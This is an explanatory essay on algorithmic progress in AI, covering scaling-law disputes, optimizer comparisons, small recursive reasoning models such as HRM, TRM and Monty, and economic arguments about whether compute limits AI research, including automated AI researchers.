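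In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise and found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained on about a fifth of the text with a similar amount of computing power. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this work.

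The table compares the two rules. The last column shows how many times as much computation Kaplan's rule uses as the best possible split. These figures come from a formula by Gundlach's team that assumes DeepMind's results are correct.

| Training budget (FLOP) | Kaplan's rule | 20 tokens per parameter | Extra computation under Kaplan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 270 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 290 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 1.01 |
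| 10^22 | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 9 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 91 billion parameters, 1.8 trillion tokens | 18 |

At 10^19 FLOP the rules recommend nearly the same model, so a test at that size could not have shown which was right. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models. His team had not counted the parameters that represent individual words, which make up a large share of a small model. They had also used a warm-up period of fixed length at the start of training, however short the run.

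The 3.7 in the 2023 total is based on the assumption that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and DeepMind's afterwards. Gundlach's team admits that outsiders don't know what recipe the developers of many models used.

### How far the curves can stretch

Anson Ho, who led the study behind the 22,000-fold estimate, found the evidence for scale-dependence suggestive but was wary of relying on one paper. Writing for Epoch AI about an earlier version of that paper, he described its method as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The strength of the effect might change with scale. He pointed out that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependence.

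*Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of that earlier version of its own research, put the total gain at more than 20,000 for the larger training runs of 2025 and attributed 91% of it to the two scale-dependent changes. The current version stops at 2023 and gives a range. The total would be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000 if the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's were up to a quarter larger or smaller and the curves still matched the experiments at 10^16 FLOP.

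Errors of that size are possible because nobody has spent years learning how to train large LSTMs. Gundlach's team tuned the learning rate for each design but took most other settings for the LSTM from a 2017 study, and they say a thorough search at every size might find an LSTM that scales better. The LSTM may have done worse partly because its training corrections ran back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer could learn from all 128 in each passage. The team did try a two-layer LSTM, but it performed worse than the single-layer one.

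Other changes may depend on scale more than Gundlach's team assumed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies of mixture-of-experts in which the gain kept growing with computation. The estimated gain was a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP in one study and a factor of 20 at only 10^20 FLOP in the other. Both exceed the constant factor of 2 that Gundlach's team used.

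Better data, by contrast, may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven collections of text from the same years, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. They warn that both figures may mislead about large models. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb poor text along with the good. Many changes to the recipe are meant to stop large runs from breaking down, which small runs rarely do. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough computation, it is best not to filter the text at all.

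Some of Patel and Han's rankings also changed within the range of compute they tested. The NeoX model's recipe beat GPT-2's in all their smaller runs but lost to it at 10^19 FLOP. This reversal may be noise in the benchmark scores.

On this evidence, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM very probably grows with scale. The size of that lead at 10^22 FLOP is much less certain, and 3,360 is a rough guess within a range that spans about a factor of 100.

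### Optimizers that lose their lead

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The standard one, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's change separately. Newer ones such as Muon and SOAP treat the weights in a layer as a matrix and adjust them together. Several papers have claimed that new optimizers train language models twice as fast as AdamW.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tested eleven optimizers on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On the smaller models, they changed one setting at a time until no change helped. They found that many earlier claims of optimizers faster than AdamW relied on comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a recipe that many papers had borrowed from GPT-3 made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100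 million parameters.

The best new optimizers were up to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at 130 million parameters, about 1.3 times as fast at 300 to 520 million, and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, where they no longer improved benchmark scores. Curves fitted to 16 of the runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. If that is right, a team that tested only small models would choose Muon for a large run and get a slightly worse model than AdamW would have produced.

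*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov and colleagues, 2025) reports another advantage that disappeared in a larger model. Optimizers that use only the direction of each correction, not its size, could beat AdamW on smaller models when each step used enough text, but not on a model of 720 million parameters.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disputed the pattern. They trained similar models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that Muon, SOAP and a third optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW. They derived how each optimizer's learning rate should change with a model's width, and made the weight decay, a steady pull of the parameters towards zero, inversely proportional to width. When they kept the small model's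 settings instead, the lead quickly vanished. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters.

So the shrinking lead may have come from the settings rather than the optimizers. Wen's team predicted the settings for its largest models from smaller ones, and at 1.2 billion parameters it checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. Qiu's team tried doubling and halving the main settings of its larger models for all four optimizers, and neither change improved the results. But it trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, while Wen's team used up to eight times as many, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Moonshot AI trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, which shows that the method works at that size, but not that AdamW would have been slower.

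Small errors matter in these comparisons because loss falls slowly as computation increases. Qiu and colleagues note that if loss falls as C^(−0.05), where C is computation and the exponent is one of the lower estimates for language models, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in computation. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore hide a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency. Wen and colleagues also found that the loss curves of different optimizers could cross more than once as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so a team that stopped its runs early to save money could pick the wrong optimizer.

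### The "Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but later stops helping and even gets in the way. The breakthrough, he wrote, comes from search and learning, which can use all the computation available. He explained that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to assume a fixed amount of it because a project lasts only a few years.

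His examples were chess, Go, computer vision and speech. In a speech-recognition contest of the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that needed much more computation. Built-in knowledge lowers the starting point of a loss curve, while a general method makes the curve fall faster.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the successes Sutton credited to computation had also taken a great deal of human ingenuity. A convolutional network recognises an object anywhere in an image because its designers made it apply the same filters everywhere. People also had to design a suitable network for each task and collect the training images. Such networks needed far more examples than a child does. Brooks added that chips were improving more slowly than before and that large training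 runs used a lot of energy. He concluded that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including the human work.

An experiment the following year tested Brooks's own example. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained Transformers on images. Transformers have much less built-in knowledge of how images work than convolutional networks do. They did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained only on the ImageNet contest's images, but better when trained on up to 300 million images. The convolutional design was an advantage until there was enough data for the Transformers to learn the same thing, as Sutton would have expected.

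Brooks was still right that people had to invent the Transformer. The LSTM is also a general method that learns from data and can use more computation. But if the fitted curves are roughly right, a developer who had kept scaling it would have needed hundreds of times more computation than with the Transformer. The *Bitter Lesson* gives a reason to doubt designs with hand-written rules, like OpenCog's RelEx, but it helps much less in choosing between two designs that both learn.

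### What a group with little hardware can find out

It takes the least computing power to learn that a mechanism fails, as routing did in small capsule networks. A small group can also measure how quickly a design improves, which is more informative than a single score. The final experiments by Gundlach's team took three days on eight V100s, Nvidia chips from 2017.

To do this, the group trains each design at several sizes, searches for good settings at every size, and fits a curve to the results. It can then predict the loss of a run larger than any in the fit, carry out that run, and measure the prediction's error. Large laboratories rely on the same method. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) states that the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

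OpenAI, though, had years of experience with Transformers and was predicting how a larger version of a design it knew how to train would perform. A comparison between two designs is more sensitive to small errors. The exponents for the modern Transformer and the one with older components were 0.093 and 0.089, which Gundlach's team treated as practically the same. By the formula for f, even that difference would make the gain 1.8 times larger after a millionfold increase in computation. An unfamiliar design will also usually have worse settings than a familiar one, and if those settings get worse as the model grows, the curve will make a good design look as though it has stopped improving.

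A loss curve also cannot show much of what people want from a system, such as whether a large run will be stable or whether the model will benefit from later training. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers needs a model that already gets some of them right, so it may barely help a small model but greatly help a large one. Designs that don't predict text, such as Hyperon, may have no suitable loss curve.

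If one design's curve is steeper over a roughly hundredfold range, that justifies trying a run ten times larger, but it is a poor basis for predicting the result of a run a million times larger. The next step is often affordable. The largest LSTM in the 2025 study used around a thousandth of 10^20 FLOP, an amount of computation that one H100 completes in about three days at 40% of its peak speed. An LSTM would take longer because it has to process its tokens in order. But a university group could afford to repeat the comparison at that size, which would reduce the extrapolation to 2023 from about five orders of magnitude to two.

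## Recent small models that reason in repeated steps

In 2025 small groups published three unusual designs that they had tested with modest computing power. Two solve puzzles by repeatedly revising an answer, and the third, Monty, recognises objects by moving a sensor over them. They are evidence against a strict hardware limit on which designs can be tested, because the groups could find out whether the mechanisms worked without a large laboratory.

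### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

An ordinary Transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which may be too few for a problem that takes many steps, such as a hard Sudoku. Language models get around this limit by writing out their reasoning. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed repeating the computation inside the network instead. Their network has fast and slow levels, an idea they took from the brain. Most of them work at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore.

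The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two modules, each a four-layer Transformer with its own state:

**fast state: z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)**

**slow state: z_H ← f_H(z_H + z_L)**

Here x is the puzzle, converted to numbers. The fast module updates its state twice while the slow state stays fixed, and the slow module then uses the result to update its own state once. The program runs this cycle twice, then reads the answer from the slow state. A network that repeats a single update tends to settle into a state that further steps change almost not at all. In HRM, each change in the slow state gives the fast module new input.

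Training through every repetition normally requires storing all the intermediate results. HRM saves memory by correcting only the last update of each module and treating everything before it as fixed. After each pass, the training program compares the answer with the correct one, adjusts the weights, and starts the next pass from the states the previous one reached. The model makes up to 16 passes per puzzle and learns to predict when it can stop. With 16 passes, a puzzle goes through the equivalent of 384 layers.

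HRM has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples for each kind of problem, with no earlier training on text. Its best-known test was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that each show two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The team made up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by rotating, reflecting, shifting and recolouring it. At test time, HRM produced an answer for every copy, and the program submitted the two most common answers.

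Wang and colleagues reported that their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and 5% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. They also claimed nearly perfect accuracy on very hard Sudokus after training HRM on 3.8 million puzzles. With 1,000 training puzzles, HRM solved 55%, while a Transformer of the same size solved none.

### ARC Prize's tests

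ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, checked the claims within about two months. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in a run that cost $148.50 including training. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

The foundation then changed one part at a time. When it replaced the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, the score fell by only about 5 percentage points, even though nobody had tuned the Transformer's settings and HRM does more computation. The repeated passes mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from making extra passes during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one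 trained with a single pass when both answered in one pass.

ARC Prize also found that HRM learned little that it could use on other puzzles. Its training data included the example pairs from the 400 puzzles it would be tested on, though not the answers to the test grids. When ARC Prize trained it on those examples alone, without the 560 other puzzles, its score fell only from 41% to 31%. When it answers, HRM receives the new grid and a code identifying the puzzle, but not the puzzle's examples, so it must have learned in training which rule goes with that code. It therefore can't attempt a new puzzle without more training. Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that earlier versions had read the examples directly, which worked well on larger datasets but less well on the small ARC set.

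The codes also take up a lot of memory, since every altered copy of a puzzle has its own. In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) counted 449 million parameters for the codes, which the usual figure of 27 million leaves out.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, simplified HRM further. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network and keeps a current answer, y, and a set of working notes, z. The network updates z six times using the puzzle, the answer and the notes, then uses the notes to update the answer. It repeats this round of updates three times in each pass, and training corrects all seven updates of the last round.

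HRM corrects only its final updates, a shortcut that depends on a theorem about states that have stopped changing. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM applies the theorem after only four updates, when the states are still changing. She also removed the second network and an extra computation that HRM used to learn when to stop. Her tests on the hard Sudokus, with 1,000 training puzzles, show how much each choice mattered.

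| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM, correcting only the final updates | 56.5% |
| TRM with one state instead of two | 71.9% |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6% |
| TRM with four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |

The shortcut that saved memory in HRM was therefore probably the feature that hurt its performance most, at least on Sudoku. TRM needs additional memory for each repetition, and some versions with more repetitions ran out of memory. A larger network did worse, probably because it memorised the few training puzzles.

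TRM has about 7 million parameters, not counting the puzzle codes, and scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the TRM paper won first place among the 2025 papers.

### Simpler and more complicated successors

Later researchers disagreed about whether such models need two states. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that HRM's gains may come mostly from repetition, but TRM lost 15.5 points on Sudoku with only one state. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) found a likely reason for the drop in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*. Their plain one-state version solved more than 99% of its training puzzles but at most 57% of new ones.

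They fixed this by making different parts of a single state change at different speeds. The fastest parts take a new value at every step, the slowest keep a long running average, and the program reads the answer only from the slower half. The new model beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku and matched it on mazes. It also beat TRM's published ARC-AGI scores by 5.4 and 0.5 points. Wang and colleagues' idea of combining fast and slow computation may therefore have been useful after all, though it didn't require two modules.

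Neri and colleagues instead added an intermediate state to HRM, TRM and a third model. They had a single graphics processor and trained for much less time than the original teams. Even for models this small, that was too little computing power to test whether the extra state helped on ARC-AGI-1, because every version, including the unmodified ones, solved almost none of the puzzles exactly.

### The cost of training and answering

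Training TRM for the ARC-AGI tests took about three days on four H100s, or about 288 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that costs about $600 to $900. The Sudoku runs usually took less than 36 hours on one cheaper card. Many university groups can afford to repeat such runs often enough to test each part of a design.

The ARC-AGI run would not have been cheap much earlier. It took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP if the H100s ran at 40% of their peak. The two graphics cards that trained the winning ImageNet network in 2012 could each perform at most about 1.6 trillion operations a second, so at the same efficiency they would have needed ten years.

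A small training set doesn't mean that training takes little computing power either, because a program may need to process the same data many times. In *Why you should forget about hardware and focus on the code*, a discussion on the forum of the brain-research company Numenta, one user argued that the code was the real obstacle to AGI, since a person hears fewer than 30 million words before learning to speak and these would fit in well under a gigabyte. But Glass and colleagues had only 1,000 original Sudokus, and their program trained on batches of 768 for 65,104 steps, or about 50 million attempts.

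Answering takes more computation than the size of these models suggests. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reusing parameters mainly reduces how many a model needs, since the network still has to run at every step. TRM runs its network 336 times for each version of a puzzle, and a puzzle grid can have 900 cells. At two operations per parameter per cell, 1,000 versions of a grid that size take about 4 × 10^15 operations. A language model with 70 billion parameters could write about 30,000 tokens with the same amount of computation.

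### Large models on the same puzzles

HRM and TRM compared most favorably with the language models available when they were released, but even then they did not beat the best of them. The large models in this table come from Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison and were all available in 2025.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, public puzzles | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| HRM, hidden puzzles | 32% | 2% |
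| TRM, public puzzles | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Glass and colleagues' model | about 50% | about 8% |
| o3-mini-high | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The comparison slightly favours the small models, because the large models' scores come from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which uses hidden puzzles. AlexNot, the program search without a neural network, scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, higher than TRM.

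By 2026 large models had almost solved ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for that model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. HRM scored 32% and cost ARC Prize $1.48 per puzzle, including all of its training. Gemini's price excludes its far more expensive training, the cost of which Google can spread over many customers. A small group can build HRM but not Gemini, though someone who only wants the puzzles solved would do better to pay for Gemini.

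Small models that start with no knowledge of other puzzles can do better than these comparisons suggest. ARC Prize reports a score of 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 for CompressARC, which trains on one puzzle at a time and uses no other data. This is remarkable for so little data, but still far below the large models' scores.

### Monty and learning through movement

Monty comes from the Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta. Jeff Hawkins, Numenta's co-founder, had worked on systems that recognise patterns through a hierarchy, as the Serre and Poggio model does. He later proposed that each cortical column, a small repeated unit of the brain's cortex, can learn whole objects by itself. Monty implements that theory with "learning modules" based on columns.

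Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator. Its sensor covers only a small patch of an object at a time. From the centre of the patch, the sensor works out a location, the direction and curvature of the surface, and the colour. As the sensor moves, the learning module stores these at matching points in a three-dimensional map of the object. The module adds to the map directly, without back-propagation, and a single observation is enough to store a point.

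To recognise an object, Monty keeps a list of guesses about what it is, how it is turned and where on it the sensor is. After each movement, it compares what the sensor detects with the maps and raises or lowers its confidence in each guess. It can also choose a movement that will tell two guesses apart. If an object could be a mug or a soup can, for example, Monty can move its sensor to where the mug's handle would be. Several modules can share their guesses and reach an answer in fewer steps.

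After seeing each object from 14 angles, Monty identified 98.6% of them at familiar angles and 93% at new ones. With noise added and every object coloured the same blue, it still identified 73.1% at new angles. When it learned the objects one after another, it forgot very little about the earlier ones, while a standard vision Transformer lost most of what it had learned.

Leadholm and colleagues estimated that Monty used about 528 million times fewer FLOP in training than a vision Transformer that matched its accuracy. Nearly all of that difference comes from the Transformer's earlier training, which processed 14 million images 90 times. A Transformer trained only on the 1,078 views of these objects, 75 times each, processed about 16,000 times fewer images in total. Monty therefore used about 34,000 times fewer FLOP than that Transformer, and it was also more accurate.

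The larger figure isn't a fair measure of efficiency, because the earlier training covered more than 21,000 categories of image, while Monty learned 77 objects. Monty also started with a built-in way of representing space, which the Transformer had to learn. A FLOP count also omits some of Monty's work, since finding stored points near a location takes many scattered memory reads. The computation Monty needs to recognise something grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows, so with 77,000 objects instead of 77 it would need a thousand times as much, unless the maps shared common parts, which the team hopes to achieve.

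Still, slow computers can't explain why nobody tested something like Monty earlier. Assuming the Transformer takes about 35 billion operations to process an image, Monty's learning took roughly 2.5 × 10^11 operations. A 500 MIPS desktop of 1998 could have performed them in under ten minutes, though producing the simulated views would have taken longer. Researchers at the time lacked the design and perhaps also a reason to look for it.

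### From narrow tasks to general intelligence

A test that uses little computing power can show that a mechanism works on Sudokus or mugs, but success on one narrow task may not carry over even to a similar one. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that replacing attention with a simpler operation raised TRM's Sudoku score from 74.7% to 87.4% but cut its maze score from 85.3% to zero. An improvement can also grow or shrink with scale, so these results are a poor basis for predicting how a much larger and more general version would do.

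Wang and colleagues gave the most ambitious answer to this doubt, arguing that HRM is a step towards "universal computation" because a system of this kind can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. They also observed it using different methods on different problems. It seemed to explore several paths at once in mazes, back up after mistakes in Sudoku, and improve its answer gradually in ARC-AGI. But they trained HRM separately for each kind of problem, and their universality argument is about what it could compute with the right weights, which training may never find. ARC Prize suspected that HRM's approach would not generalise, because the rule it learns for each puzzle stays hidden in the weights.

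Leadholm and colleagues expect Monty's method to work for much more than household objects. In Hawkins's theory, the brain uses the same kind of map for everything it knows, including mathematics and ideas about society. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), an earlier description of the plan, calls Monty a simple first version and predicts that its principles will also apply to more capable ones. So far the team has tested only whether Monty can recognize still objects. It has not yet shown that Monty can handle objects that move or have parts of their own, and nobody has shown how Monty would build a map of an abstract idea.

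Jolicoeur-Martineau made more limited claims for TRM. It gives only one answer to each question, and she suggested extending it to tasks with many possible answers. She thought other problems might need different designs or sizes, and that researchers would have to measure how such models scale. She suspected repetition works better than a larger network because it reduces memorisation, but she had no theory to support this. If she is right, the advantage could shrink when there is plenty of training data, as there is for language.

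## Whether computing power still limits research on new designs

The groups behind HRM, TRM and Monty tested their ideas on a few chips. The largest laboratories have many thousands, and most of their spending on model development goes to work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development, and another $1.8 billion on running its models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that 9.6% of the research and development spending went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

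The total comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the rest of the year. The cost of the final runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. That gives a range of about $130 million to $1.2 billion, and even the high end is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, where final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending, because chips tend to stand idle more during experiments.

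Laboratories evidently find experiments worth paying for. Their spending doesn't show that experiments are scarcer than ideas, because a laboratory with no good ideas might also spend most of its money testing bad ones. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the 90% went to unfamiliar architectures rather than new versions of the transformer. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders can skip some exploration by copying what already works. Developers of a new architecture can't skip exploration this way because they have nobody to copy.

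### What 36 successful ideas cost to test

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total computation used by the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper, including all its comparisons, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and ran on one machine with eight graphics chips. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them all in 28 hours.

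Nine of the 36 took almost no computation. Several of these do the same arithmetic faster, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. But some still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed a system with the peak speed of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on computing power. If governments had limited each project to the amount of computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, about half would have been possible. Limiting each project to the speed of eight H100 GPUs gives about the same result. He concluded that such caps alone probably wouldn't slow progress dramatically.

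The count leaves out failed experiments, earlier work that the papers built on, and later tests that checked the ideas at full scale. But researchers under a cap would have used their computation more carefully. For new designs, the sample is a bigger problem, because every item on the list is an idea that ended up in a leading transformer. An architecture that required too much computation for anyone to test could not have made the list. The study is good evidence that researchers can find many improvements to an established design with little computation, but weak evidence about how many designs they never tried.

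Among innovations that needed more than negligible computation, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the median such innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, or 25,000 times as much as the transformer paper. Barnett thinks part of the growth happened because researchers had more hardware, so they may not have needed all the computation they used.

### Compute and labour in one formula

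Economists have a standard way to describe how two inputs combine. If K is the compute available for research, L is the labour and Y is the research output, then with equal weights

**Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ**

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. If they are complements, a shortage of one eventually limits output, however much of the other is added. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(KL).

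Suppose a laboratory keeps its compute fixed at 1 and raises its labour from 1 to 100. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
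| 2 | 30 | no limit |

The same formula gives an idea of what a small group can do. If it had as many researchers as a large laboratory but a hundredth of the compute, its output would be 30% of the laboratory's at an elasticity of 2 and only 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. Careful thought makes up for much of the missing hardware at the higher elasticity but almost none of it at the lower one.

### Opposite answers from the same data

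Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computation used in training.

They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of compute and labour for the research it wants to do. If H is the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of compute, then

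**ln(K ÷ H) = constant + σ × ln(w ÷ r)**

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and σ measures how strongly the companies responded. By this measure, compute and labor are strong substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rose about 2.6% when wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute.

Whitfill and Wu's second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. If the price of an operation falls tenfold while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, a full-sized experiment costs a hundred times as much as before. In the actual data, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that they couldn't do without such experiments, whereas in the first version they were buying more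 compute as it got cheaper. The second version's estimate of the elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

Which version fits an idea depends on whether a small test can replace a large one. A faster way of doing the same arithmetic gives the same answers at any size, so the first version fits it better. The second version is closer for an architecture whose advantage appears only in large runs, which was partly true of the Transformer's lead over the LSTM.

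The data cannot settle which version is better overall. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot. According to Epoch AI, nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how the company separates research from training in its accounts. The first estimate is also uncertain, because calculating the price of compute differently lowered it to 0.89, which makes the two inputs weak complements. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour could still raise output about sevenfold.

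### Davidson's case for a weaker limit

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that compute limits AI research less than economic data suggest. Davidson considered whether AI systems that do AI research could improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. Epoch AI had objected that this process would soon stop because the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. Davidson reported that economists' estimates imply that AI research could reach at most between about 2 and 100 times its present pace, even with unlimited labour.

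He thought the lower figures were implausible for AI. Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. Under the formula with equal weights, doubling labour raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2, a difference that messy data could easily hide. If labour increases a hundredfold, output is about 15 times as high at the higher elasticity as at the lower one.

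Davidson also argued that the manufacturing figures count only additional workers, while automated researchers could also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight human AI researchers, the median guess was that replacing every researcher with one as good as the best would make progress six times as fast. Better researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. They could also switch to whichever kind of research needed the least compute.

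Davidson's most important argument for new designs is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models are useful, and that these won't need less computing power if the largest models keep growing. Davidson answered that researchers may be able to learn from ever smaller experiments. He added that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, because the number the world could run had fallen greatly over ten years.

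The historical argument is strong against the extreme case in which every advance needs a near-frontier experiment. It is weaker when applied to new architectures, because most of the measured progress could have come from better data, more efficient arithmetic and refinements of the transformer, while alternatives that needed a lot of computing power to test went untested. Larger training runs may also have made existing methods look better, if the gains from those methods grow with scale. Davidson thought the elasticity was most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which would matter little at first but a great deal after labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. He gave a 10–40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

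### What AI researchers add

By 2026 laboratories were increasing their research labour in roughly the way Davidson had imagined, though on a much smaller scale. In September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A company chart described by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The company also reports 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, and does not mean that the agents could replace three researchers.

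Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), cites two other measures from Anthropic. Code merged per engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and an April model made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

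All these measures come from companies with an interest in looking advanced, and none counts new designs. More code also doesn't mean proportionally more research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. If writing code took half of a project's time, an agent that wrote it instantly would only double the project's speed.

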